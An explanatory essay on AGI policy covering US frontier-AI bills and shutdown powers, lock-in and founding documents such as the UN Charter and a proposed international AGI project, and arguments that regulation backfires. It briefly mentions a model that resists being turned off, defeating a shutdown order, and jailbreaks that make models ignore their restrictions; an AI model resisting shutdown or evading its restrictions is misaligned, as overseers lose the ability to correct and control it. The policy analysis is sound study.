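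Finally, the developer has to obey. Under the Kill Switch bill, the company would carry out a shutdown order itself, because the Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers. Officials would check compliance afterwards through audits and inspections. Fines may be too small to matter. A June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to raise more than $100 billion from investors that autumn, over 100,000 times the penalty. The FRONTIER Act allows criminal as well as civil penalties, which executives may take more seriously. No penalty helps if the developer can no longer comply, either because it has already published the weights or because the model resists being turned off.

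One case shows that an American stop order can work. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic suspended access to its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026 because of export-control restrictions, and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted them. The government needed no new AI law to impose the restrictions. But they lasted less than three weeks, and the case is little evidence of whether a company would abandon a training run that it expected would win it the race.

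If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of success and they are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For the chain to succeed nine times in ten, each step would need to work about 98% of the time. In practice the steps are connected, because a government that takes the danger seriously will hire testers, inspect data centres and issue orders, while one that does not may fail at every step. This supports the CeSIA post's emphasis on political will. It also means that binding rules depend on the experts and institutions that supporters of the indirect view want to build.

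### State laws and federal bills

By December 2026 the United States had state laws for frontier developers in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), but no comparable federal law. Lawmakers in several states and abroad had begun to converge on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

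California's 2025 law SB 53 requires prominent AI companies to publish documents on how they follow safety practices and creates a channel for reporting severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). The vetoed SB 1047 went much further. It would have prohibited the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, required outside audits and created a state board to oversee the models, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

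SB 53 therefore helps mainly at the second step of the chain, by telling officials and the public what companies are doing. The Common Dreams article claims that no American authority has the legal power to license frontier AI, test it independently before release or halt it. Anthropic's suspension in June is an exception on halting, though it came from export controls, not a safety law.

The federal bills would fill this gap in different ways. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft its sponsors released in June 2026, and the other three followed the July breach of Hugging Face.

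| Bill | Main requirements | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, incident reports and independent audits | Commerce secretary may suspend development, release or internal use | Introduced in the House in July and since revised |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, with federal evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary may block a release or issue an emergency order | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
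| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluation and a licence before release | Government may refuse approval | Senate bill from Adam Schiff |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | The ban itself | Introduced in both houses in September |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the first three and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would cover models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities or the resources behind them grow, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, it could forbid fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and its sponsors promise civil penalties for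 violations, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, which deals with testing and verification.)

Hashim and colleagues see timing as the draft's biggest problem. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Until then, a secretary could order an emergency halt, but the embedded evaluators who might detect an emergency would not yet be in place.

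The FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version would also have barred states from imposing their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). It also adds audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original with her, had not signed on to the changes.

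The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to MIRI's halt, though it applies to only one country. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry. The ban's scope depends heavily on how the bill defines superintelligence. According to a summary quoted by WLRN, the definition includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", which is close to most definitions of AGI and far below what MIRI means by superintelligence. Crowell & Moring list other criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments, so a court that treated this criterion as sufficient might find that the ban covered existing products.

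None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects them to struggle, partly because Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The White House has opposed weaker measures than these. In February 2026 it called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable". The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

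### If development moves abroad

Critics of national rules object that strict limits in one country would move AI development to another, perhaps one with lower safety standards. This could happen because companies leave or because they stay and fall behind foreign rivals, and the two cases call for different replies.

A company cannot escape a well-drafted law just by moving its headquarters. The FRONTIER Act covers any organisation in American interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a frontier model or begun to, so it would still cover a developer that moved overseas but kept selling to Americans. Leaving would also be expensive. Anthropic, for example, has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Still, American inspectors could not freely inspect a foreign data centre, and a ban on sales would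 not stop the company from using a dangerous model internally.

The United States can also make it harder to train frontier models elsewhere by restricting chip sales, because the leading maker of AI chips, Nvidia, is American. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A bill before Congress would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. But the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, although none had yet shipped. It was also criticised for acting slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Chip controls can meet the objection only if the government enforces them more consistently.

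A foreign rival that already has chips and engineers is a harder problem. If American developers stop and a competitor one year behind continues at the same speed, the world reaches the dangerous model about one year later. The delay could be longer if the competitor had been copying the leader, but a national halt cannot stop a foreign competitor. The extra time has very little value unless researchers use it to make AI safer.

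Barnett and Scher reply that the halt must become international, though they leave open how many countries must join and how soon. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, to which Greenblatt contributed, likewise depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. National rules could prepare for such an agreement, because a government that cannot detect a large training run at home cannot show another government that it is keeping its promise to stop. Legislators could also have the most burdensome limits take effect only when rival countries accept the same ones, but then no one would be protected by those limits during the negotiations.

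## The view that founding documents set the course

An international agreement on AGI would need rules about who votes, who may change its terms and what happens when members disagree. Some philosophers and researchers think these rules could matter more than the first limits members accept. Later governments can tighten or loosen a limit, but only through the procedure the founders chose, and countries that benefit from a procedure seldom vote to give it up. If so, the people who draft the first AGI treaty, or the charter of the first AGI project, could shape decisions for decades.

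### Three tests for a clause

William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about humanity's long-term future, judges historical events by their significance, persistence and contingency. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder define the three terms in a technical report for the Global Priorities Institute. Significance is the average value, positive or negative, that a state of affairs adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long the state of affairs lasts. Contingency is how far it depended on a particular choice, judged by how things would otherwise have turned out.

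Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate. Suppose a treaty clause adds 10 units of value a year and stays in force for 50 years. If nobody else would have written it, its drafters deserve credit for 10 × 50 = 500 units. If a later conference would have adopted the same clause after ten years, the drafters deserve credit only for those ten years, so the contingency is 20% and the estimate falls to 10 × 50 × 0.2 = 100 units. A clause that scores close to zero on any one test is therefore hardly worth fighting for, however well it does on the other two.

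With AGI, when a rule lapses can matter more than how long it lasted. A voting rule that lasted a century has no effect on the decisive vote if it lapsed a year earlier. MacAskill and colleagues accept that other methods may suit some cases better, and they offer theirs mainly to help estimate what a choice achieved.

The US Constitution, Beckstead's example of a founding document, became much harder to change as it aged. Americans amended it eleven times in its first six years. According to *Amendment*, a comment in the California Law Review, they last added an amendment in 1992, and its text was already two centuries old. Congress last sent an amendment to the states nearly half a century ago, and it failed. (The American Constitution has also lasted much longer than most.)

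### How AGI could make institutions more durable

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could make institutions last far longer than any has so far. They call a feature of the long-term future "locked in" at a given moment if people had good reason to be uncertain about it before that moment and much less reason after it. Human extinction would lock in a great deal, and so would an institution that nobody could ever remove.

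Institutions lose track of their founders' aims partly because the founders die and leave ambiguous texts behind. With AGI, an institution could preserve an artificial mind that understands those aims and can judge cases that nobody foresaw. Digital error correction would keep the stored mind exact, and copies stored elsewhere would survive a local disaster.

The institution would also need staff who keep pursuing its aims. Human officials want other things too, such as status. AI staff could pursue only the aims the founders chose, if researchers learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. The systems' goals might still drift as they learned from experience. To correct for this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, explain the disputed case to it and follow its judgement. It could also brief several copies differently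 and have them vote.

Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

MacAskill applies the argument to constitutions and treaties in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A dominant country or coalition could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, then build all its military and police robots to obey that constitution. If a case was unclear, it could reload the original AGI to interpret the constitution, much as if Americans could ask James Madison what he meant instead of the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal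 to the treaty.

A founding text would not have to be permanent from the start. Leaders who can secure their power for only 10 years could use that time to find ways to hold on for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so turn a brief advantage into permanent control. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In this way, a text written long before AGI could still have effects long after it. In his example, the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds the liberal values of its Constitution into institutions that AGI enforces.

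MacAskill argues that wars, inventions and new generations may eventually stop overturning what earlier generations built, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always settles. This is his reply to the usual objection that such disturbances erase the effects of almost any choice. In the past, rulers died, could not fully control what their successors believed, and lost power to rivals with better technology. AGI could remove or weaken each of these limits.

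His reply shows that something might last, but not that a clause written this decade would. That clause would be subject to ordinary politics until somebody built the kind of institutions he describes, and a government strong enough to build them could discard the old treaty and entrench something else. *AGI and Lock-in* also argues only that extreme stability is feasible, and allows that almost nobody might choose to create an institution whose goal they could not later change. MacAskill thinks people in power would probably try, since they have so often done so before, as when Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. Holden Karnofsky, who used the idea of lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

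Even if lock-in is possible, it is not always desirable. An unchangeable institution with badly chosen values would itself be an existential catastrophe, although democracy might need some protection against change to survive.

### How the UN Charter came about

The United Nations Charter is a useful test of this view because it created a world body, gave a few states special powers and has changed little since 1945. In *Research note on the UN Charter*, van der Merwe and Hadshar trace how its main clauses came about. They spent only 20 hours on the research, relied mainly on two books, and had no expert review their work. Their dates are easy to check, but their opinions about what could have gone differently are more tentative.

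Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, began planning a new world organisation in 1939. The work stalled early in the war and resumed in 1942, when a special subcommittee met 45 times in nine months. President Roosevelt received a preliminary draft in March 1943. By the end of that year, the American draft had a small council to handle security, with vetoes for the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China. It also had an assembly of all member nations, a secretariat and a court.

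Those four powers agreed on most of this structure at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, between August and October 1944. At Yalta the following February, Stalin committed the Soviet Union to joining and demanded a veto for the great powers. When the San Francisco conference opened on 25 April 1945, only a few details remained unsettled, and the four sponsors could block any amendment that a smaller country proposed. Fifty countries signed the Charter two months later. Anyone who wanted a different structure would have had a better chance of getting it by reaching Pasvolsky's subcommittee in 1942 than by attending the conference.

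Some outsiders did reach the drafters early. James Shotwell, a history professor, founded a commission whose report became the basis for the State Department's proposal at Dumbarton Oaks. Another historian, Charles Webster, helped lead British planning and wrote case studies of earlier agreements between great powers. Both men are good examples of the prepared experts Dafoe wants funders to support. Preparation had not been enough for the League of Nations, though. President Wilson had commissioned 150 intellectuals to prepare for the peace negotiations after the First World War, but the US Senate refused to let the country join the body they helped design.

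Roosevelt and Truman tried to avoid Wilson's mistake by giving senior Republicans important roles in the negotiations. The British let the Americans take credit for much of the planning so that American voters would support it. The drafters were therefore writing for the Senate as well as for other governments, which limited how different the text could have been.

Campaigners had much less influence in San Francisco. The State Department invited only groups whose views it found acceptable, leaving out isolationists and supporters of world government. Those who attended got the word "education" into the Charter, which gave the UN some responsibility for it. They also secured references to human rights, a commission on the subject, and Article 71, which provides for cooperation between non-governmental organisations and the UN's Economic and Social Council. The conference ignored them on security,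 the veto and the supervision of dependent territories.

### The veto, France's seat and Article 71

The veto scores very highly on significance. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and its resolutions bind every UN member, unlike those of the General Assembly. Any of the five permanent members (the original four and France) can block such a decision, even if a majority of the council supports it.

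The veto also covers amendments to the Charter, which need the approval of two-thirds of the General Assembly and all five permanent members, so none of the five can lose its veto without agreeing to the change. Members have amended the Charter only five times, all between 1965 and 1973, to make room for the many new states created by decolonisation. The Charter also provides for a general conference to review its terms, but the one scheduled for 1955 never took place.

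The veto scores poorly on contingency, because a gifted drafter or a determined campaign probably could not have kept it out of the UN Charter. Congress made clear that it would not accept a UN without an American veto, and the Soviet Union would then have insisted on one too.

The scope of the veto was perhaps more open. The Charter exempts "procedural" matters, but the effect of this exemption depended on what members came to treat as procedural. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that permanent members soon used the veto on matters other than war and peace, and that this set a pattern of obstruction. A custom of using the veto more narrowly in the first years might have let the council do more, but they doubt that the great powers would have shown such restraint during the Cold War.

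France's seat was much more contingent. Churchill wanted another European power to balance American influence among the Western allies, and France had to be persuaded to accept. The seat has lasted for more than 80 years because the amendment rule protects it too. It is harder to judge how much the seat matters. A French veto changes the result only when no other permanent member would have blocked the resolution, though the threat of a veto may also change what other countries propose. France's seat therefore suggests that power can determine that a privileged group will exist without fully determining who joins it.

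The timing of Article 71, at least, was also contingent, because campaigners won the article at the conference itself. It has lasted as long as the rest of the Charter, but it gives non-governmental organisations no vote and no role in security. The Economic and Social Council, through which it works, has also become much less important than expected because other bodies took over international finance. Human rights groups might still value the article highly, but it matters little for a danger like AGI, which a security body would probably handle.

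In this one case, outsiders were least able to change the clause that mattered most. This is unsurprising when powerful governments read a draft carefully and fight hardest over whatever affects their power. It weakens the hope that a small group with good ideas could steer AGI by inserting the right words into a founding document. Such a group may have more influence over clauses like the one on France's seat, where the great powers care about the outcome but have not yet made up their minds.

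The text's long life can also be misleading, because practice can change without an amendment. The Charter required members to supply forces to the Security Council, but the committee meant to direct them had stopped functioning by 1948. Without amending the text, members also decided that a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, let Russia take the Soviet Union's seat, and gave China's seat to the People's Republic in 1971. Someone who wants to influence an AGI treaty may therefore have a second chance in its first few years, when members settle how to interpret it.

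### A convention triggered by AI progress

Forethought has proposed founding documents for AGI in a series of research notes that draw on such cases. One of the notes concerns an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI takes over research and decades of technological progress happen within years or months. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that some agreements, including ones to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion starts. Once a country knows it has won the AI race, it has much less reason to share power.

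Forethought suggests an international convention that would begin when AI crosses a threshold. Experts would choose benchmarks in advance, such as AI test results, investment in AI and measures of economic growth. A panel of experts would use these only as guidelines when deciding whether an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would promise beforehand to host the convention and to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights.

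During the month, delegates would draft treaties on subjects that few laws cover. They would decide what limits to put on further AI development and who may have superintelligence. They would also have to consider who owns resources in space, whether digital beings have rights, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably still make the final decisions, since Forethought doubts that it would accept anything else.

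The trigger has a political advantage because a declared threshold gives governments a date on which to act. Without one, they can always put off a decision, since AI improves gradually. By that date they would also know more about the danger and could use better AI to help with drafting. If the leader were well over a month ahead, it would lose little by pausing for a month.

The timing has to be right, however. The explosion could be well under way before the delegates arrive if progress is extremely fast, while ordinary politics could probably handle the problems if it is slow. Forethought's best guess is that the pace will be somewhere in between, and it suggests starting the pause as soon as the panel declares that the threshold has been reached. One reader commented that AI might meet the benchmarks without an explosion following, and that some countries might promise more because they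 never expect to have to deliver. That would help to get signatures, but those countries might not keep their promises once the panel made its announcement.

A month is also very short for an AGI convention. The San Francisco conference took twice as long, even though the great powers had settled nearly everything important beforehand. An AGI convention would have more subjects to cover, so its delegates would depend heavily on drafts prepared in advance. Forethought expects this and argues that planning a convention would encourage people to do that work early. If the comparison with the UN holds, those drafts would be the real founding documents. The rules on who appoints the panel and who gets a seat would be too, since they would be in place before anyone knew what the convention would decide.

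The convention's treaties might also become worthless if the United States grew so powerful that nobody could hold it to them. Forethought answers that the United States might choose to keep its promises, or that the treaties could require all further development to take place within an international project. The second answer depends on a workable plan for such a project.

### A draft treaty for a joint AGI project

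In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) sets out a plan and includes a plain-English draft of the treaty. He bases the plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. A joint project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, and its members would stop training frontier models for AI research elsewhere. It would hire one or more companies to do the work.

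The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and countries essential for making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill concedes that this group is unrepresentative of humanity. He chose it because he thinks the United States has to take part and would not give up much control.

Votes would depend on ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that agree to stop training frontier models would receive 10%, and further members could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the vote. These decisions include what goals and values to train into the AI, where to deploy it and whether to release its weights.

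The effect of this last rule depends on a detail of its wording. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the entire 23%, countries would hold the other 77%, and the American share of the vote would be 52 ÷ 77, or about 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could make even the major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary of the plan prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the voting rule in his draft treaty omits that condition. Under the three tests, this short condition could matter more than most of the treaty, and anyone could still add it at this stage.

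The plan adds physical controls to back up the votes. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The United States might refuse to sign because these controls would make it harder for it to take over the project.

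The treaty would be temporary. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that if AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the first project to build it could become so powerful that it is in effect a world government. They would make the treaty temporary because nobody knows how to design such a government well, and they think people would do better after more reflection, with help from advanced AI.

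They want several countries to share control because any one leader might become authoritarian. In their simplified model, each leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders must conspire to succeed, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This figure holds only if the four leaders' intentions are independent, but authoritarian movements often spread across borders. One commenter similarly argued that citizens may treat national elections as contests over the world government, which would then have a single point of failure.

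A temporary treaty also depends on the stronger members agreeing to reopen it. The UN members never held the review they had scheduled for 1955. Reopening an AGI treaty would be much harder, because the deadline could fall up to five years after AGI, when the dominant members would already control the most powerful technology in history. By MacAskill's account of escape velocity, a few years might be enough to make their position permanent. An expiry date would protect other countries only if the kill switches and divided weights still worked on that date.

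MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is a good idea. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that the intelligence explosion will be mild and that companies will solve alignment for commercial reasons. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that the organisation does not plan to continue. MacAskill still wants a good plan for one to exist in case a shock makes governments willing to act. Watney gives the same reason for having legislation ready before a crisis.

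### Texts that developers write for themselves

Developers have their own founding documents, although no government enacts them. OpenAI's charter is a set of promises about how the company will behave as it develops AGI. It works only as long as the company's leaders follow it or someone with power over them makes them.

Anthropic's constitution works differently, because the company uses it to train its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* states that the constitution directly shapes how the model behaves. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to rank responses. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude also produces training data from it. The constitution explains principles and reasons, but it also absolutely prohibits a few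 things, including helping to make biological weapons.

There is some outside evidence that the text affects Claude. Late in 2025, before Anthropic published it, Richard Weiss, a user, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, explains that the document was not in the instructions Anthropic gives the model at the start of a conversation. Amanda Askell, an Anthropic employee, confirmed that the company had used it in training. But a model can recite a text without obeying it, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

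Anthropic's constitution is highly contingent, since the company can write whatever it likes without a vote or a treaty conference. It could be highly significant if a model trained on it helps make decisions about AGI or train later models. The first version did not last long. Anthropic published it in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude had trouble applying the old instructions to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The freedom to revise the text is useful for correcting such mistakes while nobody knows how to write these texts well, but it would also let future management remove a safeguard.

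This is far from the AGI-enforced constitution MacAskill describes, because Claude does not control an army and Anthropic can retrain it. But the first project to build AGI will face the same drafting problem with far more at stake. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that the project's governing board would, by default, have the final say whenever the text was unclear or needed changing. If the project is a private company, the rule on who may amend the text could matter more than the values it lists. MacAskill's draft treaty would transfer that power from the company to the member countries by requiring two-thirds of the vote to set the AI's goals.

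## The view that policy does little or makes things worse

Other critics doubt that AI policy would lower the risk from AGI at all. Some fear extinction but expect governments to make it more likely. Others think talk of AGI distracts governments from harms that AI already causes.

The claim that a policy does nothing needs different evidence from the claim that it does harm. The testing law does nothing if developers would have run the same tests anyway, and does harm if it takes their best engineers off a more dangerous problem. Someone who claims that a law has no effect should compare the developers it covers with similar ones it doesn't cover, and find that they behave alike. Showing harm requires finding a difference, showing that the law caused it, and showing that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

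### Rules that change nothing

*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a forum post whose author wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, argues that a law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks adds little because most frontier developers already do so. The author calls the frameworks "woefully inadequate" and expects companies to drop them when they become inconvenient. A legal duty would make them harder to drop, but it could also lead companies to promise less so that they have fewer commitments to break.

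Timing could also make a law irrelevant. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* includes the claim that EU laws will matter too little if AGI arrives within about five years, before companies have adapted to them, or after more than forty, when changes in politics and technology would have eroded their influence. It collects arguments without endorsing them all.

The post on weak regulations still supports them, mainly because of what they could lead to. Incident reports and protected whistleblowers might reveal something alarming enough to make a government act. But a weak law might also cause what the author calls regulation fatigue, where politicians believe they have done enough. The most relevant study the author found, a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues, tested whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.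 The evidence was mixed and sometimes suggested the opposite.

Recent American experience provides little evidence of fatigue. California's SB 53 did not keep New York and Illinois from enacting their own laws. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte released their federal draft in June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach gave Congress a new reason to act. Growing concern about AI could explain these measures, so they don't show that one law led to the next. A weak law can also explicitly block stronger ones, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done by barring state rules on audits and incident reports.

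### Governments' own incentives

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that governments are poor guardians against misuse, in which people use AI as a dangerous tool, and misalignment, in which AI acts against human interests. Most victims of extinction would live in other countries or in the future, so they can't vote in a government's next election. Governments already leave debts to later taxpayers and subsidise fossil fuels despite climate change. They have much stronger reasons to please well-organised groups, such as copyright holders, and to build weapons that their rivals lack. Tabarrok therefore expects regulation to slow AI overall while speeding up its most dangerous uses relative to the rest.

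He cites nuclear technology as a precedent. Governments regulated it strictly, but they also raced each other to build bombs while civilian nuclear power stagnated. This shows that rules for companies don't restrain armies, but it is weak evidence that regulation makes things worse, because states might have built just as many bombs if they had left companies alone. One reader replied that anyone who fears government AI projects should want a law against them. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt would bind governments as well as companies.

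Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that supporters of regulation know how often it misfires. They want it because they expect a worse outcome without it, much as a surgeon operates on a patient who will probably die untreated. This argument is less persuasive to people who think catastrophe is less likely. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued that someone who puts the risk at 10% may see the strict controls favoured by people who put it above 80% as a serious danger in themselves. The controls could lead to totalitarian rule, or governments could prove worse than companies at aligning AI.

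Some later events fit Tabarrok's account, such as the abandoned reporting rule and the Department of War's apparent attempt to punish Anthropic. But Tabarrok also wrote that no government would consider regulating misalignment, which was no longer true by the end of 2026. Members of Congress had by then introduced bills to let officials suspend dangerous models and even to ban superintelligence. Tabarrok quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 that his own "biggest nightmare" was AI's effect on jobs. Blumenthal later sponsored a bill with Josh Hawley to put frontier models under federal oversight. None of these bills has become law, so Tabarrok may still be right about what governments will do.

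### How a safety law could backfire

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (online by July 2023) tells four short stories, which its author offers as patterns more than predictions. In one, an engineer suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has found. Her manager orders her to fix a minor facial recognition fault because the regulator will not approve the model otherwise. Congress passed the regulations before a recent technical breakthrough, and nobody has updated them. In another story, the regulator denies computing power to a group doing harmless safety research but grants it to AI companies and arms makers that have long dealt with the government.

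In another story, AI research moves to less careful countries, which is the relocation objection again. In the last, a licensing law bans powerful open-source models, so everyone has to buy AI from a few large companies, and those companies end up dictating policy to the government. If nobody could ever remove them from power, that would also be an existential catastrophe.

In the monopoly story, the ban comes in 2025, but the United States passed no such law that year. The state laws that passed apply to frontier developers, so their costs fall on the companies that profit in the story. SB 53 also concerns safety practices and severe incidents rather than requiring engineers to repair face recognition. However, the stories are about heavy regulation and these laws are light, so Senator Schiff's licensing bill would be a fairer test. Established companies are also helping to write the rules,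 as Anthropic did when it circulated its own draft bill.

*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies would present a new and more dangerous model as a slightly improved old one to avoid costly re-certification. The post compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX 8, two of which crashed within five months. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by covering substantial modifications, but somebody must decide what counts as substantial. Companies already struggle with a similar question under the EU's AI Act.

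Tabarrok cites the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) as a law that backfired. The American environmental movement of the 1970s won some of the most powerful regulations ever passed, including NEPA, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. By his account, NEPA has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so it now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels.

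NEPA has had large effects for half a century, so this example counts against the claim that policy does little. It is a more serious warning for the testing law, which would also require case-by-case approval. But NEPA is only one of the movement's achievements, and Tabarrok does not weigh it against others, such as the Clean Air Act.

Someone could accept these warnings and still support a narrower law. A LawAI commentary criticizes writers who agree that catastrophic AI risks need targeted rules but oppose the actual bills. It mentions Dean Ball's commentaries on SB 1047 and Kevin Frazier's article against New York's RAISE Act. Such critics can be right about a particular bill, as DeepSeek's cheap training run suggests they were about SB 1047's cost threshold. But if they oppose every bill without drafting one they would accept, the effect is the same as opposing all regulation.

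### Telling officials how powerful AGI could be

Officials may also draw the wrong lesson from policy work. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* describes an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm when it spreads. People who want a safety law have to explain what AGI could do. Ministers who had heard of AGI without thinking much about it may then decide to build it before a rival does. The argument assumes that nobody can make the case for such a law without discussing AGI explicitly. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* adds that intelligence agencies will hear points about AI's abilities "ten times louder" than points about its dangers.

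However, officials have other ways to learn how powerful AI is. A commenter on *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful* thinks campaigners' words matter little compared with the sudden arrival of ChatGPT. Companies also advertise what their models can do and spend enormous sums on computing. Officials therefore learn much less from a warning today than they would have when few of them had heard of AGI.

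President Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and resisted limits on the industry, which fits the prediction that politicians will notice AI's power but dismiss its danger. But this doesn't show that safety advocates caused his enthusiasm for AI. The US government also hasn't responded to the warnings by taking over AGI development, and private companies still train the country's leading models.

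The 2022 post on EU careers also warns of politicisation, which could produce research meant to sway the debate. Politicisation could also lead companies to play down the risks of their own work or release a powerful system just to show that they consider it safe.

American politics has become more divided over AI, though not in the way some people expected. *Explaining the Joke*, a defence of pausing AI development, describes liberals as believing that AGI is hype and that AI's real harms fall on marginalised communities. In 2026, however, one of the most left-wing senators, Bernie Sanders, proposed banning superintelligence. Some bills still have sponsors from both parties. The White House's opposition to the Utah bill shows political pressure on legislators, but it is not evidence that researchers have begun shaping their findings to suit a party.

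Staying silent would not keep politics out of AI safety. *Explaining the Joke* extends Watney's point about prepared proposals to public opinion. It argues that how people react to a frightening incident will also depend on which narratives they already have.

### Campaigns for a pause

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* mainly criticises campaigns that leave out their most important reason. Suppose advocates who fear extinction persuade legislators to regulate jailbreaks, tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions. Companies spend billions of dollars and solve the problem. The legislators now expect AI's economic benefits, but the advocates say the country must still wait because of the risk of extinction, which they had never mentioned. Companies fight the new demand, and the legislators have less reason to trust the advocates. The campaign has gained some time but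 made it harder to pass a law that could prevent extinction.

A reader defended modest regulation with a calculation. The reader assumed an 80% chance that dangerous AI develops slowly and a 20% chance that it develops very fast. Modest regulation was given a 50% chance of success if progress is slow and none if it is fast, so its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Another strategy was given a 5% chance in either case. On these figures, modest regulation is better as long as the chance of slow progress is above 10%. The post's author would reject the 50% figure, because he expects even slow progress to produce an AI that can kill everyone unless a law forbids building it.

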